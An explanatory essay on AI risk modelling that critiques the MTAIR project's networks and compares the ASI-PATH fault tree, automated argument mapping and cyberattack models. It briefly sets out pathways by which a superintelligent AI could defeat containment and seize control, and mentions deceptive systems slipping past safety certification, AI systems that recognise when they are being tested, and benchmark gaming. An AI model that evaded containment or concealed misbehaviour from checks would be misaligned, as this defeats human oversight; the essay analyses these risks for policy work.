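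Making a weight more accurate can still be worthwhile. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2016) gives the example of a company that uses a sales forecast to decide how much stock to hold. Rigging the forecast to predict high demand would not bring in more customers, but making it more accurate could help the company choose how much to stock. Likewise, finding out which method of forecasting HLMI works best could lead to better decisions.

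To rank policies, an analyst would have to list the available actions, estimate how much each could change and at what cost, and then calculate the effects. Nodes are a poor substitute for actions because one action may affect several nodes, and many nodes have no corresponding action.

An analyst's findings also depend on which measure they choose, as Borgonovo (2006) concluded in *Measuring Uncertainty Importance* after comparing several. Rank correlation, for example, can miss an input's effect entirely. Analytica illustrates this with the formula y = x², where x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a. Here x determines y exactly, but their expected rank correlation is zero because y falls and then rises as x increases. An input to an AI risk model could behave this way if both very low and very high values were dangerous.

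The MTAIR team suggested a sounder use of the model, which is to ask how the payoff from an alignment strategy would change if hardware progress sped up. In our example, the payoff from heavy investment is 10 points if alignment is easy and 20 if it is hard. The analyst compares the same two actions under different beliefs, so it doesn't matter that nobody can change the difficulty. But the model must first represent the effects of the actions correctly.

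### Pricing information

The value of information is the most that a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. It depends on whether that information could change the choice.

With the cost of 0.15, a funder who knows nothing about the difficulty gets 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.50 from investing heavily and 0.50 from not doing so, which is a tie. Suppose that the funder can find out first. If alignment is easy, low investment is better, with 0.80 against 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. If it is hard, high investment is better, with 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 against 0.20. The average is

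0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.525,

so learning the difficulty is worth 0.025, or two and a half points of success probability. Nobody can make alignment easier in this example, yet it is worth paying researchers to find out how hard it is.

The value of knowing the difficulty depends on the cost of heavy investment. If it cost less than 0.10, the funder would choose it whatever the difficulty, and if it cost more than 0.20, the funder would never choose it. In both cases, knowing the difficulty would be worth nothing, even though it would still change the forecast more than any other input. Knowing the difficulty is worth most at a cost of 0.15, where the funder would otherwise be indifferent between investing heavily and not.

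Real studies can also be wrong. A study that identified the difficulty correctly 80 per cent of the time would be worth 0.015, and one that was right 60 per cent of the time would be worth only 0.005. If investment cost 0.13 instead of 0.15, the 60 per cent study would be worth nothing, because the funder would invest heavily whatever the result. This is a problem for many of MTAIR's analogies, because research on brains or evolution may settle a claim and still be such weak evidence about AI that no funder would act differently.

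Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, worked through a similar case. A decision-maker has to permit, restrict or ban a useful chemical that may cause cancer. With no further information, the best choice is to restrict it, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. Someone who knew how carcinogenic the chemical was could permit it if it was inactive, restrict it if it was moderately active and ban it if it was very active. This would halve the expected cost, so the knowledge is worth $1.1 million, even though nobody can change how carcinogenic the chemical is.

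Howard and Matheson also calculated what other information would be worth to the decision-maker. Knowing people's exposure to the chemical is worth $0.4 million. Knowing both the exposure and the activity is worth $1.38 million, less than the sum of the separate values. A fallible laboratory test of the activity is worth $0.24 million, but a fallible test of exposure is worth nothing by itself, because restricting the chemical is the best choice whatever the result. An analyst can't get these figures from a list of the most influential inputs, because they depend on the decision being made.

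To make such calculations with MTAIR, an analyst would need to specify the options, their costs and benefits in the same units, what the decision-maker will know when choosing, and the error rate of any proposed study. The team asked safety researchers how more resources would change their chances of success, which covers part of the benefits. The published model includes little about costs. Its final outputs are probabilities of different catastrophes, with no measure of what a funder would give up to reduce them.

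### Predicting the effect of a policy

For a policy question, every arrow on the paths from the action to the outcome has to describe what happens when someone acts. The network also has to include anything that influences both the action and the outcome, as difficulty does in our example. MTAIR's hardware module comes close to meeting these conditions.

Shachter and Heckerman use income tax to explain the difference between learning that something is true and acting to make it true. People who learn that they will pay no tax this year may well have lost their jobs, while people who could choose to pay no tax would keep their incomes and be better off. A government could also change the tax rate, which changes how the tax depends on income instead of fixing the amount. Shachter and Heckerman define a separate value for each of these three cases and show that all three values can differ.

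The same distinctions apply to investment in alignment research. If other funders behave as in the table, they invest heavily half the time and the chance of success is 59 per cent. The net value is then 0.59 − 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.515.

| What happens | Net value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| An observer learns that funders have invested little | 0.680 | +0.165 |
| Someone makes funders invest heavily in every case | 0.500 | −0.015 |
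| Someone makes funders invest heavily exactly when alignment is hard | 0.525 | +0.010 |

The largest improvement in the table comes from good news, which nobody can produce at will. A rule that forced heavy investment would raise the chance of success from 59 to 65 per cent, but the extra cost would exceed the benefit because funders could no longer act on what they know. Even perfect targeting gains only 0.010, since these funders already invest as if they had a study that was right 80 per cent of the time.

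Learning a fact and bringing it about lead to the same prediction when nothing in a causal network influences the variable in question, or when whatever influences it can affect the outcome only through it. Shachter and Heckerman's example is a disease in which exposure leads to infection and infection harms health. If exposure has no other effect on health, the prediction is the same whether someone happened to become infected or a doctor infected them. An analyst could look for places in MTAIR that meet either condition, where a probability for someone who learns a fact can also be used by someone who brings it about.

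Actions can also have effects that the modeller didn't intend. Shachter and Heckerman recall W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for money and receives it because his son has died. Wei Dai worried that safety research might bring HLMI forward. If heavy investment did this and so cut the chance of success by 10 points, the gain from investing would fall from 15 points to 5. Without an arrow for this effect, MTAIR can't show the loss.

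MTAIR can therefore predict the effects of some policies but not others. It is most useful for questions about budgets and hardware. The path from safety funding to catastrophe contains many real causes too, but the user has to check each arrow and consider what the team left out.

### Marking what people can choose

Decision analysts solved a large part of this problem before MTAIR began. Howard and Matheson developed the influence diagram, a network that can include decisions alongside uncertain quantities. According to Lumina, they refined and popularised it as a way of communicating about decision problems. Analytica's diagrams belong to this tradition, so MTAIR's team already had the notation it needed.

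In an influence diagram, a rectangle represents a decision, and a value node represents what the decision-maker cares about. An arrow into an uncertain node means much the same as in a Bayesian network. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker will know the value of the node it comes from before choosing. If we turn investment into a decision in our example, we must remove the arrow from difficulty unless the funder will know the difficulty. The diagram gives the correct 65 and 50 per cent if we remove the arrow, and the net value of 0.525 that an informed funder can expect if we keep it.

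MTAIR's explanation of its diagrams includes no symbol for decisions. To model decisions, the team would have had to specify which nodes the user can choose, what the user will know when choosing, and the drawbacks of each option.

The project would also have had to decide who the user is. Howard and Matheson's diagrams assume a single decision-maker who takes decisions in a definite order and remembers what came before, and they treat other people's choices as uncertain events. Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* compares a patient who takes a screening test with the health-care provider who offers it. The patient decides on the treatment afterwards, but the provider can only predict that decision. Similarly, a research funder has to treat a race between AI developers as uncertain, while a government may be able to stop it, so one version of MTAIR can't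 mark the race correctly for both.

#### Which nodes an action can change

A decision node shows where someone acts, but not which other nodes the action can change. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter call a variable unresponsive to a decision if it would have the same value whatever we decided. In our example, success is responsive to investment, but the difficulty of alignment is not. The same test separates most of MTAIR's claims from its states, but the result depends on which decision is considered. For example, the compute available in 2030 may be responsive to a government's budget but not to a small charity's.

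In a causal influence diagram, the paths of arrows from a decision show what it can change and how. For MTAIR's model to work this way, its team would have had to list the nodes each decision can't affect and check that no path led from the decision to them. If someone added a decision to delay HLMI, the model would fail this check, because the arrow from HLMI's date to the remaining breakthroughs would complete a path from the decision to a node it can't affect.

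This would be less work than labelling every arrow. Heckerman (2013) points out in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* that people can reason about causes locally, without needing a causal explanation for every dependency. Most of the arrows among brains, evolution and machine learning could stay as they are, as long as no decision in the model affects the nodes they join.

A modeller can also separate what people choose from how the world would respond. Shachter gives the example of an oil company deciding whether to drill. The actual cost depends partly on the decision, so the company can't learn it before choosing. But what drilling would cost doesn't depend on the decision, so the company could pay to find that out first. MTAIR could similarly split its date for finishing a research programme into the date with more funding and the date without it.

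In our example, this would mean asking what would happen in each world at both levels of investment. If heavy investment never turns a success into a failure, 50 per cent of worlds succeed either way, 15 per cent succeed only with heavy investment, and 35 per cent fail either way. A funder who knew which of these three kinds of world they were in would pay for heavy investment only in the second, for a net value of 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.6275. That knowledge is worth 0.1275, about five times as much as learning the difficulty. It is also much harder to get, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without the funding.

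#### A switch between seeing and doing

Another fix keeps both uses in one network. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, adds a node that records how a variable gets its value. For investment, the node would have three settings: funders choose as usual, someone sets investment high, or someone sets it low. The node has no probability because the analyst selects the setting to match the question.

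The new node needs an arrow to investment. Leaving out an arrow from it to difficulty means assuming that the intervention doesn't change difficulty, and leaving out one to success means assuming that, at a given difficulty, the same level of investment works equally well whether funders chose it or someone imposed it. The second assumption could easily be false, because funders who have to spend more than they want may back worse projects.

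If both assumptions hold, the four chances of success in the table apply to either question, and the user can switch between the two answers. Someone who ignored difficulty and assumed that success depends only on investment would take the 50 and 68 per cent from the histories as the effects of choosing. Dawid warns against reading anything causal into the direction of the other arrows. The model's causal content is entirely in what is assumed to stay the same when the switch changes, and the analyst has to justify that assumption.

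This approach could have fixed some of MTAIR's backward arrows. With a switch on HLMI's arrival date, the model could treat an early date as evidence that few breakthroughs remain when the user has learned the date, but not when the user is considering a policy to change it. The switch would need an arrow to the number of breakthroughs as well as to the date, because the connection between them depends on which question the user is asking.

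| Repair | What MTAIR would have to mark | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and value nodes | Who is choosing, their options and costs, and what they will know | The best choice and the price of information |
| Causal influence diagram | Which nodes each decision can change, and by what route | Protection against treating evidence as an effect |
| Intervention switch | How a variable gets its value, and which probabilities stay the same | Separate answers for learning and acting |

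None of these repairs would establish what the causes are. Two researchers could still disagree about whether safety funding speeds up dangerous AI, but they would have to disagree about a visible arrow in the model, which is the kind of dispute MTAIR was meant to expose.

### Evidence of use

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* lists "exploration, planning, and/or decision support" among the purposes of the software. Manheim described the posts as mainly a way to inform the community about the team's progress. There seems to be no public record of a funder or policymaker using the model to make a decision. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for some of the work before the posts came out, but a grant to build a model isn't evidence that anyone relied on its results. The map may have influenced people's thinking without leaving a record. The numerical model was less likely to, since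 outsiders could get it only on request.

Later academic work took up the aim of evaluating policies. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks and reported cutting weeks of manual work to minutes. Meyer demonstrated the system on arguments such as Carlsmith's, but described the validation as preliminary and did not report any decisions based on the system.

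The system first converts a text into what Meyer calls causal structures, so it has to distinguish reasons from causes at the start. A text might argue, for example, that alignment must be hard because well-informed funders are spending so much on it. A program that treated this inference as a causal arrow from investment to difficulty would calculate that cutting investment raises the chance of success from 50 to 68 per cent.

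## How other AI risk models handle arguments and causes

Five years before MTAIR, Barrett and Baum (2016), two researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, built ASI-PATH (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), a smaller model whose boxes mostly stand for events. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision* diagrams how a superintelligent AI could seize control from humanity and cause a global catastrophe.

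ASI-PATH is a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. The catastrophe is at the top, and AND and OR gates connect it to the events that could produce it. A catastrophe requires all of these conditions:

- Superintelligence from AI takeoff is possible.
- People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself until it is superintelligent.
- Containment fails.
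- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum also added decision nodes, which MTAIR's diagrams lack. One, representing boards that review risky AI research, has a separate arrow to each type of AI project, because a board might easily stop a large laboratory project but not an AI that emerges from the internet. These arrows are causal, since they run from an action people could take to an event that action could prevent. The model shows where a review board could help, but it has no probabilities for estimating how much.

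Some of the events are still disputed claims. Some scholars doubt that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence, and no review board can change whether it could. Theorists also disagree about whether an AI would make its own goals safe. Some expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative, while others think that even an AI with the simple goal of playing chess well would hoard the world's resources to play better.

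Putting a claim among events makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. By definition, nobody can build a seed AI unless superintelligence is possible. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 0.5 chance that superintelligence is possible and a 0.3 chance that somebody builds a seed AI. The 0.3 already reflects the doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, so multiplying it by 0.5 would count that doubt twice. The right number to multiply by 0.5 is 0.6, the chance that somebody builds a seed AI if superintelligence is possible.

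Barrett and Baum handled one theoretical dispute differently, with a gate labelled "AND/OR?". They didn't know whether safe goals require measures both before and during takeoff, or whether either would be enough. Suppose the earlier measures have a 0.5 chance of failing and the later ones 0.4, independently. If either is enough, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If both are necessary, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70. Someone who thinks the two gates are equally likely to be right can average the results and get 0.45. The model shows the dispute as a question about how events combine, so readers won't mistake it for another event. MTAIR's gates are fixed, so its users can't leave that question open.

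### From a text to a network

Meyer estimated that building a model by hand, as MTAIR's team did, took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. Meyer's system, AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling), automates this work.

1. A language model reads a text and writes an outline in ArgDown, a plain-text notation for arguments.
2. A program turns the outline into questions, such as how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains and the sprinkler is off.
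3. The language model looks for the answers in the text, converting phrases such as "very likely" into numbers such as 0.85.
4. The answers go into BayesDown, an extension of ArgDown that has room for probabilities.
5. Other software builds a Bayesian network from the result and displays it as an interactive diagram.

Meyer's system extracts the structure of an argument before adding probabilities, so a person can check the outline first. Meyer separated the two stages after a first attempt reversed several causal relationships and produced different structures from the same text on different runs. The system turned Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI into a network of 23 nodes and 29 arrows.

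In a separate comparison, people took four to six hours each to convert a document by hand, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The people largely agreed about the structure but gave very different probabilities. This supports splitting the task into structure and probabilities, but it doesn't show that the arrows are causal, because people can agree on the outline of an argument and all mistake the same reason for a cause.

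Automatic checks can also miss simple errors. Meyer tested the system on a three-node example in which it rains with a probability of 0.2, and the sprinkler runs 1 per cent of the time when it rains and 40 per cent when it doesn't. The sprinkler therefore runs with a probability of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.322. The thesis's table swaps this figure with the probability that the grass is wet, giving 0.448 for the sprinkler and 0.322 for the grass. Each probability and its complement still add up to 1, so checking the totals wouldn't reveal the error. The error needn't affect later calculations, which can use the conditional probabilities alone, but a similar one would be much harder to spot among 23 nodes.

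### Does a premise become a cause?

In ordinary ArgDown, an indented line is a reason to believe the line above it. Meyer kept the layout but used an indented line to mean a cause of the line above it. Sometimes a line is both, as in one of the thesis's examples, where growth in computing power is a reason to expect more capable AI and also one of its causes.

In other cases only the first reading works. The language model has instructions to look for phrases such as "depends on", which can describe a causal relationship (a harvest depends on rain) or a logical one (a conclusion depends on its premises). Where an argument runs from an effect back to its cause, the program can fix the error by reversing the arrow. A theoretical premise is harder to handle because there may be no causal arrow in either direction. The instrumental convergence thesis is a reason to expect a particular AI to seek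 power, but the thesis neither causes the AI's behavior nor results from it.

Such a premise can still be a parent node. Suppose an AI that plans ahead has a 0.9 probability of seeking power if the thesis is true and a 0.2 probability if it is false. An analyst who gives the thesis a probability of 0.7 could include it as a node, or leave it out and enter the average, 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69. Both networks give the same probability that the AI seeks power, but the extra node also shows readers what the 0.69 depends on, which was MTAIR's purpose. Making a premise a parent doesn't make it a cause, and it does no harm as long as nobody treats the premise as something a policy could change.

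Even when a causal arrow is correct, its probability may be wrong for a policy question. In an illustration, Meyer supposes that mandatory safety certification cuts the chance that developers deploy misaligned AI from 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2. If the later probabilities in Carlsmith's chain stay the same, the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. But certification would probably catch the clumsiest systems and miss the most deceptive, so the systems that got through would be more dangerous on average. If that doubled the chance that a deployed misaligned system leads to catastrophe, the risk would be 2.4 per cent. Carlsmith estimated the risk in the world as it was likely to be, so a program can't work out the effects of certification from those estimates.

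### Models of attacks and thresholds

Some newer models contain far fewer theoretical claims because they cover narrower risks. The September 2026 workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares two of them, one by Malcolm Murray and colleagues and the other by Krystal Jackson and colleagues. Murray and Jackson both helped write the report, so it isn't an independent assessment.

Murray and colleagues (2025) start with a specific scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital with ransomware. They then calculate

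expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

An attempt has several steps, and its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The modellers estimate these numbers from historical data, then ask how much AI would change them. The next table uses invented numbers.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 150 |
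| Chance of getting into the network | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of completing the attack once inside | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $60 million |

Every row describes something that happens in the world and that somebody could act on. Better network security that brought the chance of getting in back to 0.2 would cut expected harm from $60 million to $30 million, while policing that brought the number of attempts back to 100 would cut it only to $40 million. MTAIR's safety modules can't yet support such a comparison.

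The modellers still rely on an argument, however, when they estimate AI's effect on each step. They ask experts what an AI's score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, implies about real attacks. In a companion study of cyberattacks, two benchmarks of hacking skill provided most of this evidence. The team also tried using language models in place of human experts.

A benchmark score is like the barometer reading in the earlier example. It is evidence of what an AI can do, but a developer could raise it by training on the test questions without making the AI any more useful to criminals. Workshop participants worried about this kind of gaming, and about AI systems that can tell when somebody is testing them.

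An experiment can measure the effect more directly. In an uplift study, researchers give some novices but not others access to an AI system and compare their performance. Suppose 12 of 40 people complete a hacking task with the AI and 6 of 40 complete it without. If the researchers assigned people at random, the difference of 15 percentage points estimates the effect of access to the AI, not just an association. A single study tests only one part of an attack, but nobody could run a comparable experiment on MTAIR's analogy with human evolution.

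Jackson and colleagues ask whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold at which a government or company should act, for instance by pausing deployment or ordering an audit. Expected harm isn't enough to answer this. Suppose one AI system causes $20 million of damage every year, and another has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion and otherwise causes none. Both have an expected yearly harm of $20 million, but only the second could cause damage that reaches the $1 billion figure in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk.

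Jackson and colleagues estimate the chance of crossing such a threshold with a Bayesian network that includes defences as well as attackers' abilities. The network can represent dependencies between the parts of an attack. For example, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, yet most current risk models treat such abilities as independent. But the number of probabilities needed grows quickly with the number of parents a node has. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of their 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Like MTAIR, the network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other.

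### Keeping the argument in a separate layer

The workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They discussed fault trees, Bayesian networks, influence diagrams and other formats, but didn't agree on which is best for which risk. They came closer to agreeing that the field needs several models, because different questions require different ones. A model used to set a threshold has to show clearly what happens near it, and a model used to choose defences has to represent the causal pathways correctly.

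Comparing several models also shows which conclusions depend on the modeller's choices. One model might estimate the yearly damage at $20 million and another at $200 million, while both predict that network security would help more than policing. A decision-maker could then choose between those two policies without settling the amount.

The participants also warned that a set of scenarios covers only part of the danger. If three modelled attacks have a combined 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is at least 1 per cent and could be much higher. Such a figure can still help people compare defences against those attacks, but it can't show that an AI system is safe.

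*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests using risk models as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The risk model would supply the causal pathways and probabilities, and the safety case would contain the reasons for trusting those results and for thinking they justify deploying the system. Someone who thought a benchmark was a poor guide to real attacks could challenge the step of the argument that relies on it, and the risk model wouldn't need a node called "benchmarks are reliable" among the causes of an attack.

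If an analyst divided MTAIR in this way, its nodes might go to the following places.

| MTAIR node | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available to a project | Risk model | It is a quantity that people can measure and change. |
| People notice dangerous behaviour in time | Risk model | It is an event that safeguards can make more likely. |
| The neocortex is uniform | Argument | It is a reason to expect faster or slower progress. |
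| Weight on each forecasting method | Argument | It is a judgement about how far to trust an estimate. |

The division makes it harder to confuse evidence with causes, but it can also hide how much doubt about an assumption affects the risk. Suppose a risk model gives a 1 per cent chance of disaster if an assumption about deceptive AI is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of the assumption should put the risk at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20, or 4.8 per cent. A safety case that reported the 1 per cent and discussed the assumption only in words would understate the risk by a factor of nearly five. In a network like MTAIR's, the assumption would have its own node, so the calculation would include the doubt automatically.

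Workshop participants also proposed that modellers record the assumptions behind each number, the evidence for them, and how confident people are in them. This could reduce the problem, because an analyst could then change the doubtful assumptions, rerun the risk model, and report in the safety case how much the result changed.

### What the narrower models leave out

How much a model of events misses depends on what people disagree about. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied this using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. They used language models to break each guest's opinions about AI risk into chains of premises. A premise could be about what is true now, what will happen, why something happens, what a term means or what is desirable.

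In these chains, unlike in AMTAIR's networks, a link from a premise to a conclusion is a step in the speaker's reasoning. Claims about causes appear inside the premises. For example, a speaker might argue that people should stop building superintelligent systems because one failure of such a system could be irreversible. The method can therefore record causal claims without treating every reason as a cause, but it has no probabilities and can't calculate a risk.

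Truong and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, 7,526 contained a disagreement. In each pair, they used language models to look for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled their other differences. These results are from the study's revised version of September 2026.

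| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Most of the remaining disagreements were about definitions. Speakers made many claims about present facts but rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed much more often about how things work and what will happen. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts.

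The exact shares should be read with some caution, because podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts and people often leave their values unstated. The study used language models to infer missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was coherent, and 42.5 per cent of the evaluative premises were inferred this way. The results also depend on the method. In the first version of the study, from December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had a single root disagreement, a factual one about whether anyone can control advanced AI. In the revised version they have three, about a forecast, a causal claim and a factual claim.

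Two-thirds of the root disagreements in this debate are about causes and forecasts, but models of events don't suit many of the causal disputes, which are about AI in general. A common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Some optimists replied that engineers design AI whereas evolution shaped animals, so AI will lack the drives that might lead it to harm people. In MTAIR these would mostly be claim nodes, but they would add nothing to a model of ransomware attacks.

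Leaving out theoretical disputes is an advantage when modeling ransomware. A health ministry deciding whether to pay for better hospital security needs to know how attackers get in, how often they try and what would stop them, and it can check some of the answers against past attacks. It doesn't need a theory of machine motivation. For an AI that escapes human control, there are no past cases to count and no established list of the steps involved. Anyone who draws those steps therefore has to take a side on the theoretical disputes, even if the finished diagram shows only events.

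A government considering a pause in AI development would therefore need both kinds of model. It could run a model of events once with the optimists' assumptions and once with the pessimists'. If a pause looked worthwhile in both cases, or in neither, the government could decide without resolving the theoretical dispute. If the results differed, it would need something like MTAIR's map to find out which claims the decision depended on.
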